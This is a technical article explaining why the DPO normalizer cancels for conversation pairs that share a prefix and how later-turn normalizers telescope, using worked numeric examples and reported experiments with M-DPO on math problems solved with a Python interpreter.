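# When the normalizer cancels in multi-turn direct preference optimization: shared conversation prefixes and random replies

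## Direct preference optimization, conversations and the normalizer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, shifting the model toward the response that someone marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to the human comparisons. They then sample responses from the language model and use reinforcement learning to train it to produce higher-scoring ones. DPO needs neither the reward model nor sampling during training, and instead trains the language model with a classification loss. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as existing methods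 for controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding single-turn dialogue.

The shortcut depends on canceling a normalizing constant in the exact solution of the training problem. The constant is different for each prompt, and nobody can calculate it for text. When both responses answer the same prompt, they share the same constant, so it drops out of the comparison. Conversations complicate this because a support agent or coding assistant replies many times, each time to a longer text with its own normalizing constant. Between its replies, the text also gains user messages and tool outputs that the agent or assistant did not write.

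### The penalized objective and the preference model

Write s for the text the model has to reply to, a for a reply, and π(a|s) for the probability that the model, or policy, gives that reply. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen model, usually the one that developers have after supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training. RLHF and DPO look for the same thing, the policy that maximizes

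E_{a∼π}[r(s,a)] − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

Here r(s,a) is the reward of the reply, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on replies that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted to, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies. They used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

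A set of comparisons does not contain r. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | s) = σ(r(s,a₁) − r(s,a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two replies have equal rewards, an annotator is equally likely to choose either one. If the rewards differ by 1, the annotator chooses the better reply about 73 percent of the time. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change any annotator's behaviour.

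### From rewards to log-ratios

The derivation starts by folding the penalty into the expectation, since both are averages over replies drawn from π:

E_{a∼π}[r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))]

Now take the reference policy, multiply each reply's probability by exp(r(s,a)/β), and divide by whatever makes the results sum to one. This gives a new policy

π⋆(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

with the normalizer, or partition function,

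Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(s,a) = β log(π⋆(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s)

Put that back into the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(s) − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π⋆(·|s))

The policy π appears only in the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the optimum, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z(s). This maximum matters more than one would expect from the original derivation, because in a conversation it becomes the value of reaching a given point.

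*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula for π⋆ as Bayes' rule. Here π_ref is the prior over texts, the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence, and π⋆ is the posterior. Z(s) is then the denominator of Bayes' rule, which statisticians have long found hard to compute.

DPO's step is to write the rearranged equation twice, for two replies a₁ and a₂ to the same s, and subtract:

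r(s,a₁) − r(s,a₂) = β log(π⋆(a₁|s)/π_ref(a₁|s)) − β log(π⋆(a₂|s)/π_ref(a₂|s))

The term β log Z(s) stood in both lines and has gone. The left side is exactly the gap that the Bradley-Terry model needs, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Call β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) the log-ratio of a reply. With a_w for the reply that the annotator preferred, a_l for the other, and π_θ for the model in training, the loss for one comparison is

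−log σ( β log(π_θ(a_w|s)/π_ref(a_w|s)) − β log(π_θ(a_l|s)/π_ref(a_l|s)) )

A developer can compute every quantity in the DPO loss by running two models over two known texts. Gradient descent on the loss raises the probability of a_w and lowers that of a_l, and the update is stronger the more the current log-ratios favor a_l over a_w.

Dropping β log Z(s) loses no information about preferences between replies to the same prompt or about the optimal policy, because the term depends only on the prompt s. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function f(s) of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. This argument requires both replies in a pair to share the same s, which the original experiments ensured by construction. For the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 openings of film reviews, sampled four completions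 of each, and formed the six possible pairs within each opening.

### Why nobody computes Z

Z(s) is a sum over every possible reply, and there are far too many replies to compute it directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which models build text) and replies of exactly 100 tokens, the sum has about 10^470 terms, each needing a probability and a reward.

Z(s) can still be estimated by sampling replies from the reference policy and averaging exp(r(s,a)/β) over them. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this for each prompt in the training set, then estimates β log Z(s) as β times the logarithm of the average. This estimate is too low on average because the logarithm is concave.

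Noise is a bigger problem than bias. The exponential lets a few rare, excellent replies dominate the average, and a modest sample will usually miss them. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) analyzes this noise in an appendix for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ_r. Its formulas imply that the relative error of an average over n samples is the square root of (exp(σ_r²/β²) − 1)/n. Reducing that error to 10 percent takes about 170 samples when σ_r equals β, but about 810,000 when σ_r is three times β. At DPO's default of β = 0.1, a σ_r of 0.3 is enough to require the larger number. Rafailov and colleagues call the normalizer "expensive to estimate", which is more accurate than "impossible", but the number of samples needed can be prohibitive, and a conversation requires a new estimate at each turn.

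### A conversation as a sequence of turns

To extend the derivation to conversations, we need to describe them as decision processes, with states, actions and a rule for what comes next. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) and *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) both do this at the level of turns. The state is the prefix s, the whole conversation so far, including user messages and tool outputs. The action a is one complete reply by the model. An outside reply o, either a user message or a tool output, is then drawn from a distribution P(o|s,a) that the developer typically does not know. Appending a and o to s gives the next prefix. A trajectory is a prefix together with everything that follows it.

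Treating turns rather than tokens as actions matters here because it introduces chance between actions. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat each token as an action, so the next state is always the old text plus the token just chosen. When each turn is an action, the next state also includes someone else's reply, which can be random.

A user's reply can also look random because it depends on something the model can't see. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), a simulated user acts on a profile that the researchers sample at the start of each episode and never show to the model. Even if the profile fully determined the user's replies, the prefix alone would not, because users with different profiles could produce the same prefix, and P(o|s,a) averages over those profiles.

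The objective now adds up rewards over the turns and subtracts a penalty at each reply of the model. Outside replies carry no penalty, since the model does not choose them. There is no discounting of later turns in what follows, although Jiang and colleagues allow for it. Solving the problem means working backwards. At the last turn nothing comes after the reply, so the single-turn solution applies as it stands, and the best attainable value is β log Z of that last prefix. One turn earlier, a reply is worth its immediate reward plus the average of those best values over the outside replies that may follow. This gives three definitions, each feeding the next:

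Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E_{o∼P(·|s,a)}[V(s,a,o)]

Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

V(s) = β log Z(s)

Q is the soft action value of a reply and V the soft value of a prefix, with V = 0 once the conversation has ended. In the version of Xiong and colleagues, all reward arrives at the end, as a single utility of the finished trajectory. The optimal policy has the same shape as before, with Q in the place of r:

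π⋆(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

so that the optimal log-ratio of any reply is Q(s,a) − V(s).

V(s) is called "soft" because it lies between the average of Q under the reference policy and the maximum of Q, whereas an ordinary value function takes the value of the best available action. V(s) is close to the maximum when β is small and close to the average when β is large. It is standard to treat V and the normalizer as one quantity in two notations. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024), for example, writes Z as exp(V/τ), with τ for β. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues define Q differently, adding β log π_ref(a|s), which leaves V unchanged but makes the formulas look different.

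The earlier DPO comparisons were between two replies with known rewards. In a conversation, Q depends on everything that may still happen, and the practical way to learn about it is to let conversations run, which researchers do by branching. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), a simulated coach and client talk until they reach a selected coach turn, the branch point. There the coach samples several utterances from the same history, each utterance starts its own branch, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs of sibling utterances. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) similarly generates N candidate replies to one history, then simulates a fixed number of further turns for each before scoring.

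### Answer now or ask a question

The following example is small enough to solve exactly. A user sends an ambiguous request, and the model can either answer immediately, based on its best guess of what the user meant, or ask for clarification. Zhang (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, studied this choice with real question-answering data. Zhang suspected that ordinary labelling discourages useful questions because annotators judge a reply only on what came before it. Labels based on simulated later turns improved the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 5 percent when answers were compared with those expected under different interpretations of each question.

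In the stylized version, answering now yields a utility of 0.6 for certain. If the model asks instead, the user replies usefully with probability 0.55 and otherwise leaves, which yields utility 0. Any answer the model gives after a useful reply yields utility 1, so the soft value of the prefix ending in that reply is exactly 1. The reference policy answers half the time and asks half the time, and β = 0.5.

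The soft action value of answering is 0.6. For asking it is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55. The normalizer follows:

Z(s) = 0.5 × exp(0.6/0.5) + 0.5 × exp(0.55/0.5) = 0.5 × 3.320 + 0.5 × 3.004 = 3.162

and V(s) = 0.5 × log 3.162 = 0.576. The rest is subtraction and one division.

| | Answer now | Ask a question |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soft action value Q | 0.600 | 0.550 |
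| Optimal log-ratio, Q − V | +0.024 | −0.026 |
| Optimal probability | 0.525 | 0.475 |

The optimal policy stays close to the reference policy. Answering is better by only 0.05, which at β = 0.5 raises its probability by two and a half percentage points. At β = 0.1 the probability would rise to 0.622. At β = 0.5, a policy that always answered would get a reward of 0.6 minus a penalty of 0.5 × log 2 = 0.347, for a net 0.253, far below the reference policy's 0.575. The optimal policy gets 0.576, which equals V(s), as it must.

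The difference between the two log-ratios is 0.05, which is the gap between the two values of Q. V(s) cancels, as it did for a single prompt. But annotators never read a conversation worth 0.55, because each conversation that begins with a question is worth either 1 or 0. The conversations that continue also pass through another prefix, which has its own normalizer.

Papers disagree about whether these normalizers rule out DPO on conversations. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that Z(s) cannot cancel in multi-turn tasks under the penalty used here, because it depends on the current state. Other researchers nevertheless run DPO on pairs of conversations that branch from one history. These pairs share a state at the branch point but not afterwards, which raises the question of whether a shared prefix restores the cancellation.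 Xiong and colleagues derive a DPO loss for whole trajectories, but call it valid only when the preceding text determines each outside reply, as it does for the output of most code that a model writes and runs. The preceding text does not determine what a user will say, so a second question is whether the normalizers still cancel when replies are random.

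## What a shared starting point cancels

Two conversations that start from the same prefix also start from the same soft value, so that value drops out when someone compares them. This part of the single-prompt argument carries over to conversations whatever the user says later. To see what it rests on, take a case in which the model has one reply left to make and the conversation then ends. The argument runs:

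1. An annotator's probability of preferring one conversation to another depends only on the difference between their utilities.
2. Under the optimal policy, the utility of a conversation equals the log-ratio of the reply plus V(s), the soft value of the prefix before it.
3. Both conversations have the same prefix, so V(s) is the same number in both.

It follows that the preference depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

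### Testing the premises

The Bradley-Terry model makes preferences depend on utility differences by definition, but V(s) also cancels in other models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that difference is Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a slightly different curve but still depends only on the utility difference, so V(s) cancels there too. Any bias about the subject matter also cancels in both models, since an annotator who dislikes tax questions will mark down both replies to a tax question.

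The premise fails if no utility lies behind the preferences, for example if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They look for a policy that annotators prefer to any alternative, without converting preferences into utilities. This avoids the assumption but gives up the equation from which DPO gets its loss.

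The equation relating utility to log-ratio is a rearrangement of the formula for the optimal policy. In longer conversations it gains a chance term, which collects the surprises in the outside replies. Xiong and colleagues write the utility of a whole trajectory as the sum of the log-ratios of the model's replies, the soft value of the opening prefix, and this chance term. If two trajectories share a prompt, subtracting their utilities cancels the opening soft value, whether or not the chance terms also cancel. With different prompts, a start term remains, equal to the difference between the soft values of the two opening prefixes.

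The remaining condition is that the soft values are equal. V is a function of the prefix, so identical prefixes guarantee this. Different prefixes could have equal soft values by coincidence, but the evidence suggests that their values often differ. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) divides 1,500 instructions from the UltraFeedback preference dataset into three quality groups and examines the best and worst of several responses to each. Both the best and the worst earned higher rewards when the instruction was good. V(s) lies between the average and the maximum reward, so a shift in the rewards of both the best and worst responses probably changes V(s).

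Prefixes within a single conversation differ too. In the emotional-support dialogues of *MICA* (2026), the expected return from a turn onward rose with the turn number, while immediate rewards showed no trend. *MICA* therefore normalized returns separately at each turn. These returns come from a policy in training and are not soft values, but they also measure how much a model can still gain from a given point.

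### A pair with two different prefixes

In the earlier example of an ambiguous request, V(s) = 0.576 and an immediate answer is worth 0.6. A second conversation has a prefix s′ that contains a clear request. The reference policy is equally likely to give a brief answer worth 0.85 or a full answer worth 0.945, so V(s′) = 0.90 at β = 0.5. An annotator compares the immediate answer after s with the brief answer after s′.

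| | Immediate answer after s | Brief answer after s′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.600 | 0.850 | +0.250 |
| Soft value of the prefix | 0.576 | 0.900 | +0.324 |
| Optimal log-ratio | +0.024 | −0.050 | −0.074 |

The annotator will prefer the brief answer about 56 percent of the time because its utility is higher by 0.25. It has this advantage because its conversation started from an easier request, and the start term of +0.324 is larger than the whole gap. The brief answer is the worse of the two options after s′, while the immediate answer is the better of the two after s.

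The ordinary DPO loss has no start term, so it fits the difference in log-ratios to +0.25 when the correct value is −0.074. If this is the only pair in training, one policy that fits it perfectly gives the brief answer a probability of 0.622 and the immediate answer 0.378, while the optimal probabilities are 0.453 and 0.525. The trained model would then favor the worse reply after both prefixes.

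Balanced data does much less damage. Suppose the dataset contains all four pairings of a reply after s with a reply after s′, in equal numbers and with enough labels to determine each preference probability. Nearly every pair now pushes up the probability of a reply after s′, but those probabilities must still sum to one, so the pushes mostly offset each other. The loss is lowest when the brief answer has probability 0.472 and the immediate answer 0.565. The model ranks the replies correctly after both prefixes, but its preference is too weak after s′ and too strong after s. This balance is not safe to assume in practice because, as Sun and colleagues point out, preference datasets typically compare each response only once.

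Adding V(s′) − V(s) inside the logistic function would correct the loss, but a developer would have to estimate both values. Richemond and colleagues learn such an estimate of V for unpaired responses.

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to train on pairs with different instructions. Its loss, Joint Preference Optimization, uses the joint probability of instruction and response, so each log-ratio gains a term β log(p_θ(I)/p_ref(I)) for the instruction I, where p_θ is the model in training and p_ref is the reference model.

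In theory, this extra term is what the comparison needs. If the model chose the instruction and the response together, the penalized objective would have one normalizer for all combinations, which would cancel in every pair. At that optimum, the extra term equals V(I) minus a constant, so its difference between two instructions is the start term. But the model has to change the probabilities it gives to users' messages. In the example, the ratio of the probability of s′ to that of s would have to be about 1.9 times its value under the reference policy.

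With a Mistral-7B model, Bansal and colleagues' method had a higher win rate than DPO, by 5.2 percentage points on summarization and 3.3 on dialogue. This is evidence that comparisons across instructions contain useful information, but not that the ordinary DPO loss can use them.

People can also make such comparisons fairly consistently. Two human annotators agreed on 69 percent of summary comparisons and 70.1 percent of dialogue comparisons when both responses answered the same instruction, and on 62 and 68.8 percent when the instructions differed. However, the annotators judged which response better answered its own instruction, so they may already have made allowances for difficult instructions. Their labels would then be closer to the quality of the decision than to raw utility, and the start term in those labels would be smaller than the gap in soft values.

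### What same-prefix pairs leave undetermined

Adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prefix does not change any preference between continuations of that prefix. Same-prefix pairs therefore determine rewards only up to an arbitrary function of the prefix. This matters for anyone who uses a DPO-trained model as a reward model by treating its log-ratios, often called implicit rewards, as scores.

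Rafailov and colleagues show that, among equivalent reward functions, DPO selects the one whose normalizer equals 1 for every prompt. Its soft value is therefore zero everywhere, so an easy prompt and a hopeless one get the same baseline. In the example, the immediate answer has a utility of 0.6 and an implicit reward of +0.024, while the brief answer has a utility of 0.85 and an implicit reward of −0.050. Each reward is correct relative to the alternatives after the same prefix, but comparing the two rewards with each other puts the answers in the wrong order.

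*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects training pairs by the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt. This is safe because the constant missing from both rewards cancels in the gap. Selecting prompts by the level of their implicit rewards would not be safe, because the constant would not cancel.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count how many numbers a policy leaves undetermined in the reward. Their agent maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a penalty for leaving a uniform reference policy. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. A policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because its probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, and they prove that for any choice of value function,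 some reward produces the same policy. The example has two prefixes with two replies each, so there are four utilities. The optimal policy gives two numbers, which leaves V(s) and V(s′) undetermined.

More pairs of the same kind won't determine the part of the reward that the existing pairs leave open. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from an agent's behavior under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, but a fixed set of preference pairs includes neither kind of variation.

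A separate reward model can learn from comparisons between responses to different prompts. It gives each prompt and response an unrestricted score, so these comparisons can put all the scores on one scale. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting a reward model to same-prompt pairs, and argue on theoretical grounds that cross-prompt pairs can be better. DPO needs a shared prefix because it uses probabilities as scores, and the probabilities of all responses to a given prefix must sum to one.

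### Which pairs share a start

Two whole sessions share a starting point if they begin from the same task prompt, even if they diverge at the model's first reply. Xiong and colleagues compare trajectories of this kind, and Lang and colleagues also assume that the two conversations share an initial context. Lang and colleagues compare whole conversations because a rater can't easily judge a clarifying question without seeing what follows, which is much the same reason Zhang simulated later turns.

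The start term cancels between whole sessions that share a task prompt, even if they diverge at the first reply. If the comparison covers only suffixes, the sessions must share everything up to the point where the suffixes begin. Suppose two sessions share a task prompt and diverge at the first reply, and a developer discards the first four turns of each and trains on the rest. The remaining parts begin from different prefixes, so the start term no longer cancels. *BranPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for agents with long tasks, cuts a trajectory at one step and samples several suffixes from the remaining prefix, so all of them have the same starting value.

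The normalizer also cancels in groups larger than two. *TMPO* (2026) trains diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on groups of trajectories that branch from one point. It divides each trajectory's probability by the group's total, which cancels their shared normalizer.

The start term need not cancel when two sessions open with different user messages, even if both users want the same thing, unless the method changes the penalty itself, as some session-level methods do. If one customer writes only that an order is late and another includes the order number, the second prefix is probably easier. Close paraphrases may have nearly equal soft values, which makes the start term small but not necessarily zero. The same applies to sessions with different system prompts, or with the same user messages but different search results before the comparison begins.

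### Same text, different circumstances

Two branches can have the same prefix text but differ in a hidden user profile or the contents of a database. The soft value V(s) still cancels, because it depends only on the text.

In the ambiguous request, a user who gets a question replies usefully with probability 0.55. Suppose that 55 percent of the users who send this request are patient and always reply usefully, while the other 45 percent are impatient and always leave. The model receives the same text from both, so asking is worth 0.55 and V(s) is 0.576 in every branch. Someone who knew the user's type would calculate a soft value of 0.839 for a patient user and 0.385 for an impatient one, but those values assume a policy that can adapt its reply to the type, which the model can't do.

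In one branch, the model asks a patient user a question and gets a utility of 1. In another, it answers an impatient user and gets 0.6. The utility gap is 0.4, although the optimal log-ratio is 0.05 lower for asking. The soft values cancel, so the remaining 0.45 is the difference between the utility of 1 and the 0.55 that the question was worth when the model asked it. The user's hidden patience acts as chance after the branch and does not affect the start term.

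This accounting assumes that, given the text, both branches draw the hidden state from the same distribution. Reusing an environment can violate that assumption. If a coding agent alters a database in one branch and the developer doesn't reset it, the next branch always runs on the altered database. The prefix text is the same, but the tool outputs no longer follow P(o|s,a), and sampling more branches in the same order won't average out the difference. The developer has to restore the database before each branch.

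## How the normalizers of later turns cancel when replies are deterministic

After the branch point, the two conversations have different prefixes, and each prefix has its own normalizer. Each later normalizer cancels within its own conversation rather than against a normalizer in the other. The soft value of a prefix is added as part of the previous reply's value and subtracted as the baseline for the next reply, so it cancels when the log-ratios are summed over the conversation.

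### A conversation with two turns

Suppose the model replies twice. It gives reply a₁ to the opening prefix s₁, an outside reply o₁ follows, and the model gives reply a₂ to the new prefix s₂, which ends the conversation. Suppose also that s₁ and a₁ fully determine o₁. The first reply is then worth its immediate reward r₁ plus V(s₂), with nothing to average over, and the last reply is worth only its own reward r₂. Since an optimal log-ratio is always Q − V,

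log-ratio of a₁ = r₁ + V(s₂) − V(s₁)

log-ratio of a₂ = r₂ − V(s₂)

The sum is r₁ + r₂ − V(s₁). V(s₂) was in both lines with opposite signs.

We can illustrate this with the ambiguous request from the earlier example, after two changes. First, the user always answers the model's question usefully. Second, the model can then give a full answer worth 1 or a hasty answer worth 0.5, and the reference policy is equally likely to give either. An immediate answer is still worth 0.6, and β is still 0.5. The prefix after the user's reply has a soft value of 0.5 × log(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e) = 0.810, so asking is worth 0.810, and V(s) rises to 0.716.

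| Conversation | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Sum | Utility | Utility minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | −0.116 | – | −0.116 | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Ask, then full answer | +0.094 | +0.190 | +0.284 | 1.000 | 0.716 |
| Ask, then hasty answer | +0.094 | −0.310 | −0.216 | 0.500 | 0.716 |

The last column equals V(s) in every row. Asking and then answering fully has a utility 0.4 higher than answering now, and the sums of log-ratios also differ by 0.4. The value 0.810 cancels, even though only one of the two conversations passed through that prefix.

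The cancellation is also visible in the probabilities. The optimal probability of a₁ contains the factor exp(V(s₂)/β), which is Z(s₂), and the optimal probability of a₂ has Z(s₂) in its denominator. Their product is

π_ref(a₁|s₁) π_ref(a₂|s₂) exp((r₁ + r₂)/β) / Z(s₁)

This is the single-prompt formula with both replies treated as one long response. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same result for tokens, working backwards from the end of a response. So when outside replies are deterministic, a conversation is a single-prompt problem in which some of the text comes from outside the model.

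### The general identity

Now let the model reply H times, and let the outside replies be random. Rearranging the definition of Q at turn h gives

r_h = β log(π⋆(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h)) + V(s_h) − E[V(s_{h+1})]

The expectation is over the outside reply o_h, and it is zero at the last turn, where no prefix follows. Summing over all turns gives the utility U on the left. On the right, every soft value after the first appears once as the value of the prefix that the conversation reached, and once, with a minus sign, as the value expected one turn earlier. Pairing these gives

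U = V(s₁) + Σ_{h=1}^{H} β log(π⋆(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h)) + Σ_{h=1}^{H−1} ( V(s_{h+1}) − E[V(s_{h+1})] )

The last sum is the chance term. The proof uses only the definition of Q and the formula for the optimal policy. Xiong and colleagues derive the same equation for a utility assigned at the end. Two of their intermediate lines omit the penalty coefficient in front of the logarithm, but the final equation includes it.

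If the conversation so far determines each outside reply, V(s_{h+1}) always equals its expectation and the chance term is zero. In the original example, where the reply is random, the chance term is +0.45 after a useful reply and −0.55 after a departure.

The identity holds for each trajectory, not just on average, as long as the reference policy gives every reply in it nonzero probability. This is useful because the conversations in a preference dataset often come from a different model than the one being trained. Before DPO existed, *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a method that relies on the same property. It trains a policy and a value function together by penalizing violations of a similar equation along stretches of a trajectory. Because the equation must hold on any path, the method can also learn from stored trajectories that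 earlier policies produced.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) states the version without a chance term, in which the log-ratio of any whole trajectory equals its reward minus V(s₁). The states also need not be texts that record the full history. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) mentions robotics as a setting where DPO-style methods apply because the dynamics are deterministic.

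### Different lengths and a common end

For two trajectories with the same start and deterministic outside replies, subtracting one identity from the other leaves

U_w − U_l = (sum of log-ratios in w) − (sum of log-ratios in l)

The Bradley-Terry model uses this gap. The two sums can have different numbers of terms, for example when the model answers immediately in one conversation and asks a question first in the other. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues explicitly allow the preferred and rejected trajectories to have different lengths.

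The cancellation requires both trajectories to run to the end. If a developer cuts a conversation after k replies, the rewards so far equal V(s₁) plus the first k log-ratios minus V(s_{k+1}), and that last term does not cancel. Suppose the developer cuts the example just after the user's reply to the question. The reward so far is zero, the log-ratio of the question is +0.094, and the soft value of 0.810 remains uncancelled. Rafailov and colleagues therefore require preference pairs to start at the same state and end at a terminal state, after which there are no more rewards.

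*DiaTool-DPO* (2025) trains tool-using models on pairs of dialogues that share a user request and a list of available tools but can differ in length. Later states contain tool outputs and users' answers to questions about missing details. The shared opening removes the start term, but the later normalizers cancel exactly only if the dialogue so far determines those outputs and answers.

The same telescoping limits what we can learn about single turns from comparing whole conversations. Suppose we add Φ(next prefix) − Φ(current prefix) to the reward of each turn, where Φ is any function of the prefix that is zero at the end. These terms sum to −Φ(s₁), which is the same for both trajectories in a pair, so no preference changes. In the example, the data would look the same if the question earned 0.81 and the full answer 0.19 instead of 0 and 1, with the hasty answer at −0.31 in both cases.

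The optimal policy does not change either, so a model can still learn how good each reply is relative to the alternatives. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with tokens. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between whole summaries, then gave it two versions of a summary of a post about a job offer. In the second, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token-level log-ratios changed mainly at these two errors, although nobody had labeled individual tokens. This qualitative example does not measure how reliably DPO assigns credit across the turns of a conversation.

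### Immediate reward or soft action value

This cancellation contradicts Shi and colleagues' claim that normalizers cannot cancel in multi-turn tasks because they depend on the state. Their objective sums discounted rewards over a whole trajectory, but the optimal policy they quote is the single-turn solution, with the immediate reward r(s,a) in the exponent. They label it as single-turn, then use it to support their claim about multi-turn tasks without deriving the multi-turn solution.

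At any turn before the last, the single-turn solution describes a policy that chooses each reply for its immediate reward. In the example, asking a question earns no immediate reward, so this policy asks 23 percent of the time. The optimal policy asks 60 percent of the time, because Q includes the value of what the user's reply makes possible.

With Q in the exponent, the previous turn offsets each later turn's β log Z. If r belonged there instead, these terms would have no offset, the 0.810 would remain in the comparison between asking and answering, and Shi and colleagues would be right.

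In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues note that the original DPO derivation relies on Q being equal to r, which is no longer true once a response consists of several actions. They substitute Q for r, sum over the actions and recover the DPO loss. Xiong and colleagues do the same for turns.

Random replies are a real obstacle to the cancellation, but Shi and colleagues base their objection on the normalizer's dependence on the state, which does not by itself prevent cancellation. Their formal description of the task has a transition function that maps each state and action to a single next state, which would make the cancellation exact, although they later write transition probabilities.

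The cancellation also holds with discounting. If the rewards and penalties t turns after the start both carry a factor γᵗ, the log-ratio at that turn is r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). Multiplying by γᵗ and summing removes every soft value except the first, so the only change to the loss is to weight each log-ratio by γᵗ. If the discount applies only to the rewards, the unweighted sum works.

Shi and colleagues' loss penalizes changes in how often the policy visits each state and action. Models trained with it scored higher than models trained with DPO on most of their test sets. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to DPO's normalizer, but they also suggest that their loss helps by giving more weight to early replies, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the normalizer.

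### The loss and the outside tokens

Replacing the optimal policy with the model in training gives the loss that Xiong and colleagues call multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO. For one pair it is

−log σ( Σ_h β log(π_θ(a_h^w|s_h^w)/π_ref(a_h^w|s_h^w)) − Σ_h β log(π_θ(a_h^l|s_h^l)/π_ref(a_h^l|s_h^l)) )

with w for the preferred trajectory and l for the other. Anyone implementing this from the paper should check the sign. Xiong and colleagues print the losing sum first, which would train the model toward the losing trajectory, but the DPO gradient they write out later has the correct order.

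Both sums run only over the model's replies, because outside replies carry no penalty. A language model can give a probability to any text, including tool outputs, so a standard DPO program that treats everything after the prompt as the response will include the tool outputs in its sums.

This gives the model a way to lower the loss without choosing better replies. Suppose the pair compares asking a question before giving a full answer with answering immediately, and the reference model gives the user's reply in the example a probability of 0.10. The log-ratios need to differ by 0.4. Raising the predicted probability of the user's reply to 0.223 adds 0.5 × log 2.23 = 0.4. This fits the pair perfectly, but the model asks questions exactly as often as before. In a losing trajectory, training lowers these probabilities instead, so the model learns to assign low probabilities to genuine tool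 outputs.

Xiong and colleagues fix this with a mask. They set the training label of every token in the user's turns, including the interpreter's messages, to −100 to exclude those tokens from the loss. The model still reads the outside replies as part of the prefix, but training no longer rewards or punishes it for predicting them.

### Experiments with a Python interpreter

Xiong and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested M-DPO on mathematics problems. The model could write Python code, read the result and continue for up to six rounds. At every step, the researchers reran all the code in the conversation in order and returned the last piece's printed output or error message. The prefix and the new code therefore determine the output, unless the code, for example, draws random numbers without a fixed seed or reads the clock.

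The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on 510,000 worked solutions. They then divided 60,000 problems into three sets, one for each round of preference training. In each round they sampled 30 trajectories per problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous one. They checked the final answers and paired a random correct trajectory with a random incorrect one, which usually gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs. They also discarded trajectories in which the model ignored a bug in its code but still reached the right answer, because it had sometimes memorized the answer.

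Over three rounds, the accuracy of Gemma-1.1-7B rose from 77.5 to 83.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 percent on the harder MATH benchmark. The most important baseline here is DPO without the mask. Each cell below gives GSM8K accuracy followed by MATH accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO without mask | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
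| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
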